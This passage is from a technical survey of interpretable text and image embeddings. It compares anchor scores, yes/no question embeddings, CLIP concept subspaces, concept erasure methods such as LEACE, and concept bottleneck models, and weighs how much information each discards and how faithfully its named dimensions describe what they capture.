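The anchors span the plane, so the scores lose no information, yet the second document now ranks above the first. Using sᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺s′ in place of s·s′ would avoid this, because it equals the inner product of the projected vectors. Wang and colleagues compare the scores directly, without this correction.

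Scores also tend to be positive, which makes unrelated texts look alike. On the four anchors that Wang and colleagues show, the title about named entity recognition and a title about a patch antenna have a cosine of 0.85. Subtracting 0.5 from every score lowers their cosine to −0.77.

### Choosing the anchors

Farthest-point sampling selects anchors that are far apart. It starts with one text and repeatedly adds the text whose distance to its nearest anchor is largest. If texts lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10 and the first anchor is at 0, the second is at 10 and the third at 4. Wang and colleagues applied this to AnglE embeddings of a corpus of about 6.8 million texts, after removing the long ones. Long texts made worse anchors in their tests, perhaps because each covers several subjects. The method tends to select outliers, and an unusual text may be a poor label for a coordinate.

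Farthest-point sampling generally did best in a comparison with random sampling and K-means clustering that used between 20 and 800 anchors. Random sampling caught up at 800, and K-means did worst. The comparison did not include principal components or random directions, so it shows that varied anchors help, but not whether 500 anchors preserve more than another 500-dimensional subspace would.

### Losses by task

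The table shows average scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity, averaged over seven datasets, is the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs. Retrieval, averaged over six datasets, is nDCG for the top ten results. Clustering, averaged over seven datasets, is the V-measure, which compares the clusters with known topics.

| Encoder | Task | Full embedding | 500 anchors | 200 anchors |
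|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | Similarity | 85.93 | 82.82 | 81.99 |
| AnglE | Retrieval | 56.19 | 46.68 | 45.57 |
| AnglE | Clustering | 42.11 | 38.67 | 38.39 |
| ModernBERT | Similarity | 85.07 | 79.49 | 78.74 |
| ModernBERT | Retrieval | 50.75 | 35.84 | 31.54 |
| ModernBERT | Clustering | 41.55 | 33.42 | 32.17 |
| SBERT | Similarity | 80.02 | 78.55 | 77.84 |
| SBERT | Retrieval | 48.31 | 43.24 | 40.92 |
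| SBERT | Clustering | 38.87 | 39.36 | 37.94 |

With 500 anchors, retrieval lost between 10% and 29% of its score, and similarity between 2% and 7%. ModernBERT lost the most on every task. This may be because Wang and colleagues chose the anchors with AnglE, and texts that are far apart in AnglE's space may be closer together in ModernBERT's.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. With AnglE and 500 anchors, the clustering score fell from 51.72 to 37.63 on newsgroup posts but rose on three of the seven datasets, including questions from Stack Exchange (36.72 to 38.82).

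SBERT's improvement in average clustering is doubtful. Wang and colleagues list their SBERT encoder as all-mpnet-base-v2, which has 768 dimensions. But the scores they give for its full embeddings are identical to those that *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists for all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which has 384. If the anchor scores came from the larger model, the table compares two different encoders. If they came from the smaller one, 500 anchors almost certainly span the whole space, so the projection discards nothing. Either way, the gain does not show that discarding dimensions improves clustering. The same doubt applies to SBERT's losses on the other two tasks.

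### Why retrieval suffers most

A search must pick a few relevant texts from thousands, many on the same subject, and nDCG counts only the top ten. Small changes in distance can therefore push a relevant text out of the results. The similarity datasets contain pairs that range from unrelated to equivalent, and small changes affect their order less.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano offer a related explanation, which is that retrieval depends on subtle relations between texts while clustering needs only the details that distinguish the groups. They used each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours to estimate the intrinsic dimension of embeddings, which is roughly the number of dimensions needed to describe how the points are arranged. For the model gte-Qwen2, the estimate was about 11 with instructions for clustering, 22 for classification, 32 to 36 for retrieval and 38 for similarity. These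 estimates help explain why retrieval loses more performance than clustering, but not why it loses more than similarity.

Altered distances probably cause much of AnglE's retrieval loss. Going from 1,024 dimensions to 500 anchors lowered its score by 9.5 points, but going from 500 anchors to 200 lowered it by only another 1.1. Discarding dimensions usually does the opposite, with each further cut lowering the score more than the last. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first coordinates of gte-Qwen2's 3,584-dimensional embeddings, retrieval fell by 1.6 points at 512 dimensions, by another 1.9 at 256 and by another 3.6 at 128.

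On two of the six collections, AnglE also scored higher with 200 anchors than with 500. Farthest-point sampling adds anchors one at a time, so the set of 500 presumably includes the 200 and preserves all the information they do. Information loss therefore cannot explain the lower scores with 500 anchors.

A third piece of evidence comes from the similarity task, where Wang and colleagues tried other measures of how close a text is to an anchor. Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance lowered the average from 82.82 to 80.76. For unit-length embeddings, each measure determines the other, so both contain the same information. A change of geometry alone can therefore lower the score by about two points, compared with 3.1 for the whole method. Repeating the retrieval tests with the corrected inner product, sᵀ(AAᵀ)⁺s′, would properly separate the effect of geometry from that of lost information.

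### The cost of fewer dimensions

Tsukagoshi and Sasano provide a baseline for the loss from reducing the dimension alone, although for different encoders. Keeping the first k coordinates and setting the rest to zero is an orthogonal projection onto a subspace with unnamed axes.

On clustering, gte-Qwen2 lost only 0.9 points when they cut its embeddings from 3,584 dimensions to 128. The encoder E5-large lost about 13 points when they cut it from 1,024 dimensions to 128. The task and the final dimension were the same, so the difference comes from the encoders. The small loss for gte-Qwen2 also applies only to some tasks, as its scores with 128 dimensions show:

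| Task | All 3,584 | First 128 | Random 128 | 128 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87.15 | 86.85 | 86.79 | 85.40 |
| Clustering | 68.40 | 67.52 | 67.44 | 68.40 |
| Retrieval | 69.22 | 62.17 | 61.80 | 62.95 |
| Similarity | 84.76 | 81.52 | 82.42 | 83.45 |

Random coordinates did about as well as the first ones, so gte-Qwen2 does not simply store the most important information at the front. Principal components did best on three tasks but worst on classification.

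A small loss may therefore reflect redundancy in an encoder's embeddings rather than a good choice of directions. AnglE's clustering loss of 3.4 points with 500 anchors is much larger than gte-Qwen2's 0.3 points at 512 dimensions, but much smaller than E5-large's 13 points at 128. Measuring how much of AnglE's loss is due to the anchors would require reducing its embeddings to 500 dimensions in other ways and repeating the same tests.

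Classification is a particularly weak test of a subspace. With only its first two coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34, slightly more than E5-large with all 1,024 (75.69). This may be partly because gte-Qwen2 receives an instruction with each text, such as to classify a film review's sentiment. The instruction may concentrate the relevant information in a few directions. If two arbitrary coordinates can do this well, a good classification score with named axes is little evidence that the names capture what matters.

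### Embeddings made of yes/no answers

An anchor score shows that two texts are similar but not in what respect. Wang and colleagues tried to make the scores more specific by using four encoders, each trained on a different task: grammar, similarity, sentiment, or whether a passage answers a question. This method averaged 61.39 on three similarity datasets, compared with 81.38 for the ordinary method with AnglE. The change of encoders may account for much of this difference.

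In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced QAEmb. Each entry in a QAEmb embedding is a language model's answer to a yes/no question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so each entry measures an explicitly named property. They used these embeddings to predict brain activity in response to language. With few questions, QAEmb did significantly better than an established interpretable method.

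Sun and colleagues developed a more general version, CQG-MBQA. They grouped about 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters and asked a language model to write questions whose answer is yes for texts in one cluster and no for other texts, including some from neighbouring clusters. For example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks and rays better than one about living in water. After they removed weak and duplicate questions, 9,614 remained.

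Answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million texts with GPT-4o-mini would have cost an estimated $244,551. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network for each question to predict the answer from a text's AnglE embedding, which reduced the cost to about $41. Each network is nonlinear and rounds its output to 0 or 1, so the answers are not linear projections. Even if each answer came from projecting the embedding onto a single axis and applying a threshold at zero, scores of 0.1 and 5 would both become yes, while 0.1 and −0.1 would become opposite answers.

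The number of entries is also a poor guide to how much information these embeddings preserve. The 1,024 numbers in the AnglE embedding determine all 9,614 answers, so the answers cannot contain more information about a text than those numbers do. All the methods in the next table start from AnglE, so their losses are comparable.

| Method | Entries | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
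| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.93 | 56.19 | 42.11 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.82 | 46.68 | 38.67 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.60 | 29.97 | 35.48 |
| Questions in QAEmb's style | 10,654 | 65.20 | 17.19 | 29.02 |

The retrieval averages cover the six collections that Wang and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues report an average of 30.30 for CQG-MBQA over seven collections. They also produced the results in the last row by generating questions in QAEmb's style and answering them with their own networks, so these results are a poor guide to how well the original QAEmb does the task it was built for.

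CQG-MBQA loses almost half of AnglE's retrieval score but only 10% of its similarity score. BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, reached 43.23 on the same collections, only 3.5 points below LDIR, and its results can be explained by listing the matching words. For search, then, neither kind of question embedding is worth the loss of accuracy.

The networks' answers to CQG-MBQA's questions matched the language model's 96% of the time. But 88% of the language model's answers were no, so always predicting no would have scored 88%. When a network predicted yes, the language model's answer was no 26% of the time. Explanations consist mostly of questions answered yes, so some of the listed properties are likely to be wrong. The error rate may be higher in ordinary use, because half of the texts sampled for each question came from the cluster the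 question was written to describe.

### Cognitive load

Sun and colleagues measure how easy an embedding is to interpret by its cognitive load, the number of questions answered yes for both texts in a pair. For binary embeddings u and v, this is the inner product u·v. The average on the similarity datasets was 449 for CQG-MBQA, 1,467 for QAEmb-style questions and 6 for a simple count of words.

Cognitive load usually rises with accuracy. As Sun and colleagues added questions to CQG-MBQA, its similarity scores improved and then levelled off at about 3,000 questions, while the load kept growing. Raising the network's probability threshold for a yes answer reduces both load and accuracy. Users can choose a balance from a plot of accuracy against load.

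The load is the number of statements in an explanation, regardless of whether they are true or helpful. An embedding whose answers are all no has a load of zero. The load also does not explain the similarity score. Two texts that share three yes answers have a cosine of 0.75 if each has four yes answers in total, but only 0.1 if each has 30. To understand the difference, a reader also needs the answers that the texts do not share.

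The inner product of embeddings with continuous values is not a count. Wang and colleagues report a load of 47 for LDIR with 500 anchors but acknowledge that the measure does not apply. Dividing every score by ten would reduce the load to 0.47 without changing any cosine. They also tried a version that sets a text's 25 highest scores to 1 and the rest to 0. Its load was 14, but its similarity score fell from 82.82 to 75.87, more than twice the drop from replacing the full embeddings with anchor scores.

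In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the explanations without losing accuracy. They divided the texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into up to five smaller ones, and repeated the splitting twice more. They wrote questions for the clusters at each level, so the questions are more numerous and more specific at deeper levels. The networks again predict the answers from AnglE embeddings.

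| Level | Questions | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.94 | 6.39 | 26.27 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 16.71 | 32.61 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 27.29 | 36.93 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 31.62 | 38.04 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt by Oda and colleagues | 16,419 | 79.28 | 30.93 | 38.16 |

Retrieval again declines most when there are few questions. The deepest level does about as well as the rebuilt CQG-MBQA, so the hierarchy adds little accuracy. Its advantage is that an explanation can replace several specific questions with a single general one. Oda and colleagues match each question to a more general one at the level above, using a language model to estimate whether a yes to the first implies a yes to the second. These replacements reduce the load without losing accuracy, because the embeddings stay the same.

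Replacing specific questions with general ones improves the trade-off curve but can make the explanations less accurate. For many pairs of levels, the specific question implied its general replacement in just over 67% of cases, which leaves up to a third in doubt. In one example, two texts about blood pressure shared four yes answers, which the method reduced to two general questions, halving the load. A question about whether the information appears in "a clinical or educational context" was replaced by one about whether the article discusses "physical or anatomical concepts". An educational text need not discuss anatomy, so the explanation makes a claim that the original answer did not support.

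Oda and colleagues also compared levels using equal numbers of questions. When a yes answer required a probability above 0.7 from the networks, general questions tended to do better than specific ones, especially in small sets. At that threshold, the answer to most specific questions is no, so they provide little information. With a threshold of 0.3, there was little difference.

Oda and colleagues say their method needs fuller human evaluation. One option is to have people predict rankings from the explanations alone, as Park, Kim and Ko did for sparse autoencoders. Such a test could show whether shorter explanations are easier to use, and whether replacing specific questions with general ones makes people's predictions worse.

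### Part-of-speech subspaces in CLIP

CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so one can use words to choose a subspace and then project images onto it. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues used this in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) to separate what an image shows from how it looks, assuming that nouns mostly describe objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance.

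To find a noun subspace, they look for directions along which nouns vary a lot and other words vary little. Let Xᵢ contain the embeddings of words from part of speech i, one per column. They choose a matrix W with k perpendicular columns of length one to maximise

(1 − λ)‖WᵀX₁‖² − λ Σ‖WᵀXⱼ‖²,

where X₁ holds the nouns, the sum runs over adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The solution is the k leading eigenvectors of (1 − λ)X₁X₁ᵀ − λ Σ XⱼXⱼᵀ. With λ = 0 and centred data, these are the principal components of the nouns. Oldfield and colleagues set λ to 1/2 and adjust for the different numbers of words.

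Suppose nouns have variances of 5 and 4 along two coordinates, and the other words have variances of 4 and 1. The first principal component of the nouns is the first coordinate, where they vary most. But the objective is ½(5 − 4) = 0.5 along the first coordinate and ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 along the second, so the method selects the second. This retains less of the nouns' variance (44% instead of 56%) but excludes more of the other words' variance.

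CLIP compares embeddings by their direction, so they can be treated as points on a sphere. Projecting them usually moves them off the sphere. Oldfield and colleagues therefore map the embeddings to a flat space that touches the sphere at the embeddings' mean, project them there and map them back. The whole operation is not linear, but near the mean it behaves much like an orthogonal projection of centred data.

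They tested the noun subspace on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by choosing the class name with the most similar embedding. Accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets, with a median change of one percentage point across all 15. It rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet and from 37.8% to 44.7% on a dataset of facial expressions. It fell from 62.5% to 61.0% on a dataset of flowers. A zero-shot classifier cannot learn to ignore irrelevant directions, so removing them can improve its accuracy.

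These gains do not show that a small interpretable subspace is enough, because Oldfield and colleagues kept 500 of the CLIP model's 512 dimensions. Projecting onto the same number of principal components left almost every score unchanged, so the choice of directions to remove does seem to matter. But the 500 remaining dimensions share the single label "noun", which a person could not use to interpret their individual values.

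### Sparse combinations of concepts

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, give much more detailed descriptions. Their method, SpLiCE, describes an image as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases. The concepts come from the captions of a large collection of images. For an image embedding z and a matrix C with one concept's embedding in each column, the method finds weights w ≥ 0 that minimise

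‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wⱼ.

The method allows only nonnegative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no clear opposite. It also subtracts the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean concept embedding from each concept embedding, because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space.

The 15,000 concepts almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so the loss comes from using only a few directions for each item, as with sparse autoencoders. Here the number is usually between 5 and 20. The penalty λ also shrinks the weights. Suppose an image has inner products of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 with three perpendicular concepts and λ is 0.25. The weights are then 0.55, 0.15 and 0, so the third concept is lost and the first has almost four times the weight of the second instead of twice. The reconstruction has a cosine of 0.88 with the original, compared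 with 0.92 for an orthogonal projection onto all three concepts.

The measured loss depends heavily on the test. SpLiCE kept most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy and did much better than when random vectors replaced the concepts. On photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for whether the person wears glasses. But the cosine between the original and reconstructed embeddings was often no higher than with the random vectors.

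Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings contain both meaning and noise, and that their concepts capture only the meaning. This would explain both results, but the classification tests cannot show that it is true. Zero-shot accuracy depends only on which class name is closest to the image, so it does not reflect losses that leave the closest name unchanged. Some tests are even less sensitive. On a dataset of objects in different states, a linear classifier trained on the original embeddings scored 88.3% both on those embeddings and on reconstructions from about four concepts.

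At least part of the loss on ImageNet came from concepts missing from the vocabulary, not from noise in the embeddings. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

The relevant measure also depends on how people use the method. Bhalla and colleagues propose SpLiCE both as an explanation of CLIP's embeddings and as a replacement for them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as primarily a method of interpretation. If the reconstructions replace the embeddings, the main loss is in task accuracy. If they only explain a model that still uses the original embeddings, its accuracy does not change, but the explanation may omit information that the model uses. In a study with 20 ImageNet images, people found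 SpLiCE's explanations more relevant to the images and more informative than those of two earlier methods. However, they judged the listed concepts and could not see what the explanations left out.

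## Testing what the discarded part still contains

Measures of loss show how much a projection discards, but not what information the discarded part contains. One way to find out is to train a probe on the residuals alone, r = x − Px. Suppose the subspace is a single danger axis. If a probe can separate dangerous animals from harmless ones using only the residuals, directions outside the axis also contain information about danger. If a probe can predict another label from the residuals, such as whether an animal lives in water, the projection has discarded information useful for that task.

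A successful residual probe does not prove that the scores lack anything, because the residual may repeat what they already contain. If every embedding has the form (s, s), where s is how dangerous the animal is, the axis (1, 0) gives the exact value of s, and so does the residual (0, s). A residual probe can also fail when the projection has lost information. Suppose the score and the residual are independent coordinates, and a label is "yes" when they have the same sign. The residual alone then predicts nothing, but together with the score it determines the label. Comparing a probe on the full embedding with a probe on the scores estimates the conditional information defined earlier, which measures what the projection lost. A probe on the residual alone shows whether someone could recover the property after its axis is removed. This matters most when the aim is to remove a property, and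 much of the evidence comes from attempts to remove gender.

### Gender in debiased word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from word2vec by subtracting each word's projection onto the gender direction, except for words such as "mother" and "queen", which are gendered by definition. They also adjusted dozens of gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he", so that every neutral word, such as "nurse", was equally close to both words in a pair.

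Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered, including from a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last entry of each vector, which users could then drop. They labelled each word male or female by its original projection onto the line between "he" and "she", and left out words that are gendered by definition.

One test sorted the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters without using their gender labels, then measured how well the clusters matched those labels. Another trained a nonlinear support vector machine on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests.

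| Test | word2vec, before and after | GloVe, ordinary and gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Removing one direction hardly changes the similarities between words. The gender direction accounts for little of an occupation's embedding, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "teacher" without it. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's neighbours had originally leaned male. Removing the gender direction from word2vec lowered the correlation between this count and the word's original score on that direction only from 0.74 to 0.69.

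The classifier may be recognising topics such as care work or sport, which go with gender in the training texts, so these results do not show that the residuals contain gender as a separate property. Gonen and Goldberg argue that such associations are the real danger, since a system that screens job applications could learn to favour men through them without using any explicitly gendered word. For someone who only wants to describe words, the gender score is still a good measure of whether a word leans male or female, but it omits some of the information associated with that leaning.

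### Iterative nullspace projection

If removing one direction is not enough, you can remove more. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows for a property with two values.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, and call its weight vector w₁.
2. Project every embedding onto the orthogonal complement of w₁, so that this classifier gives every item the same score.
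3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and remove its weight vector w₂ in the same way.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, so all the rounds together amount to a single orthogonal projection. Each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to GloVe, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs, such as "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%. People who choose seed words therefore miss many of the directions that go with gender.

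A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. A support vector machine of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same embeddings, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that no gender information remains.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. But the number of rounds overstates how many directions one has to remove, because each round removes a classifier's weight vector rather than the difference between the class means. In the earlier example, where the class means differ by (2, 1), removing the best classifier's direction leaves them 1.34 apart along the perpendicular direction, and a new classifier is still correct 64% of the time. Removing the direction of the mean difference instead would make the means equal in one step.

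Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested this on the same gender task. A single projection that removed the mean difference blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, for any set of embeddings with class labels, equal class means are necessary and sufficient to block linear prediction of the labels.

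- Every class has the same mean embedding.
- Every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with the labels.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the loss that logistic regression minimises are both convex. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. If all the class means are equal, a linear predictor has the same average prediction in every class, so its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant prediction.

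LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that equalises the means. It centres and whitens the embeddings, removes the directions that correlate with the labels by orthogonal projection, and then reverses the whitening and centring. For two classes, this reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·d)] d,

where m is the overall mean, d is the difference between the class means and w = Σ⁻¹d is the direction of the best linear classifier. LEACE moves each item along the mean difference, by an amount that depends on the item's classifier score. In the example, it multiplies the centred embeddings by the matrix with rows (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, 0.5). This matrix is not symmetric, so the projection is oblique, as it is in general for LEACE. For equal classes, the three ways of removing a direction compare as follows.

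| What is removed | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier direction, orthogonally | 2.40 | 64% |
| Mean difference, orthogonally | 4.65 | 50% |
| Mean difference, with LEACE | 3.75 | 50% |

An oblique projection can change the embeddings less than an orthogonal one because erasure only requires sending the mean difference to zero, which leaves the choice of subspace open. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point only within a given subspace. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate is unrelated to the label and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which reduces the mean squared change to 1.

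Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, by a factor of up to 1.25 in the example above. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, the activations grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing in an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The LEACE guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose every item in class A has the value 1, while items in class B have the value 2 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1. Both means are 1, so logistic regression can only return a constant. Yet a threshold at 1.5 classifies 95% of items correctly if the classes are equally common. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the projection, since new data may have slightly different class means.

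Nonlinear predictors can recover far more than linear ones. If one class forms a ring around the other, both have the same mean and LEACE changes nothing, but the distance from the centre separates them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embeddings, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. A failed probe cannot prove that a property is absent, because the embedding could contain it in encrypted form, which no feasible probe would find.

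Information can also remain within subgroups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. Suppose that among patients with the same diagnosis, those with and without tubes have equal means. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean embeddings with and without the diagnosis, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of tube patients and other patients who have it. The overall means of the tube patients and the others then differ by

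(π₁ − π₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is zero only if tubes and the diagnosis are unrelated or the diagnosis does not affect the mean embedding. So erasure cannot equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis and still preserve the linear signal for the diagnosis.

After LEACE, an attacker who wasn't given the diagnosis predicted tubes less accurately than they could have from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings would have passed a common privacy check. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. changed LEACE to equalise the means within each diagnosis, which restored most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary LEACE.

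The same effect may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and used the embeddings to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. No linear predictor could detect gender across the whole set, but the embeddings of people in the same profession probably still contained information about it.

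### Testing whether a model uses a property

If erasing a property makes a model worse at a task, the model probably uses that property, as long as the erasure removes little else. Belrose and colleagues tested this for part of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and had their greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed only 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11. The choice of method therefore changes the conclusion about where the model relies on part of speech.

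They also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. The table shows the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better). SAL is an orthogonal projection that removes as many dimensions as LEACE but doesn't adjust for correlations between entries.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
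| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing random directions had little effect, which is good evidence that the models depend on part of speech or something closely tied to it. How much they depend on it is much less certain. The effect was far larger with SAL than with LEACE, and even LEACE left Pythia 12B worse than a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token from its frequency (2.66 bits). A model that has lost only part of speech should not do worse than that baseline, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

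### Measuring information in both parts

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, split a language model's representation of a text into its projection onto a concept subspace and its projection onto the orthogonal complement. They used the model's own next-word probabilities, rather than a trained probe, to compute how much information each part provides about a concept such as verb number, which distinguishes "walks" from "walk".

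Correlations make this difficult. Suppose a model only ever produces "goes", with probability 0.7, and "walk", with probability 0.3. Even if one direction encodes grammatical number perfectly, the complement still identifies the verb, and number can be inferred from the verb. The complement therefore contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing this to zero would require erasing the verb as well.

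Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining the concept part of one text with the complement of another, chosen independently. With these artificial combinations, they compute four ratios, each of which should ideally be 1:

- erasure, the share of the information about the concept that is absent from the complement
- encapsulation, the share of that information that the concept subspace provides
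- containment, the share of the other information about the next word that is absent from the concept subspace
- stability, the share of that other information that the complement preserves

The study used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace for each concept. Besides verb number, it tested grammatical gender in French and whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative about food, service, noise and ambiance.

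| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average over all concepts and models | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

A single direction provides about half of the information about verb number, and removing it leaves almost a quarter in the complement. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining information comes from correlated properties that mislead LEACE or from a nonlinear encoding. For the restaurant concepts, erasure ratios ranged from 0.29 to 0.84.

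An incomplete subspace can still be enough to control a model. When Guerner and colleagues replaced the concept part of a text's representation with that of texts requiring the other verb form, both models chose the intended form almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same replacement failed for French gender.

### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an input and then uses only those predictions to choose a label. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) added such a bottleneck to already trained image networks. For each concept, such as stripes, they fitted a linear support vector machine to the embeddings of 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The support vector machine's weight vector c is the concept's direction, and an image with embedding x gets the score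 x·c / ‖c‖². A sparse linear classifier then predicts the label from the scores.

To recover lost accuracy, they kept the first predictor fixed, trained a second linear predictor to correct its errors, and added the two outputs. The table shows accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, average precision for COCO-Stuff, and AUROC for the two skin lesion datasets.

| Dataset | Original network | Concept scores | With second predictor |
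|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-100, using 170 concepts reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the second predictor recovered 16 of them. Replacing these concepts with 527 text descriptions embedded by CLIP reduced the initial loss to 10 points, which suggests that the choice of concepts caused much of it. The second predictor receives the whole embedding and can also reweight the concept scores, so the recovery doesn't measure only what the projection discarded. Training the second predictor on x − Px would isolate the discarded part.

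Eight concepts were enough for almost full performance on HAM10000. This is not very surprising, because a linear classifier needs just one direction to separate malignant from benign lesions, and the network had been trained on that dataset. On ISIC, a different collection, performance fell by 8.5 points with the same eight concepts.

High accuracy does not show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with the same number of random ones and got similar accuracy. If the embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace, the scores on m random directions almost always determine them exactly, so a classifier can reconstruct the embeddings from the scores even if the directions don't represent the named concepts.

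Another test used images of simple objects with known shapes, colours and textures. Even when the concept directions were learned from visually different images, a classifier trained on the concept scores was correct every time. But applying the true rule for deriving an object's class from its concepts reduced accuracy to 21%, because the scores were often wrong and the trained classifier had compensated for the errors. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a newer bottleneck that is more accurate than three earlier ones across 11 datasets, but its accuracy should also be treated with caution as evidence that its concepts match their names.

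### Leakage

A score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, which is called leakage. Suppose zebras score about 0.7 for "striped" and tigers about 0.9. Both count as striped, but a classifier can use the difference to tell them apart, and the explanation "because it is striped" would then be misleading. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict that a person is male.

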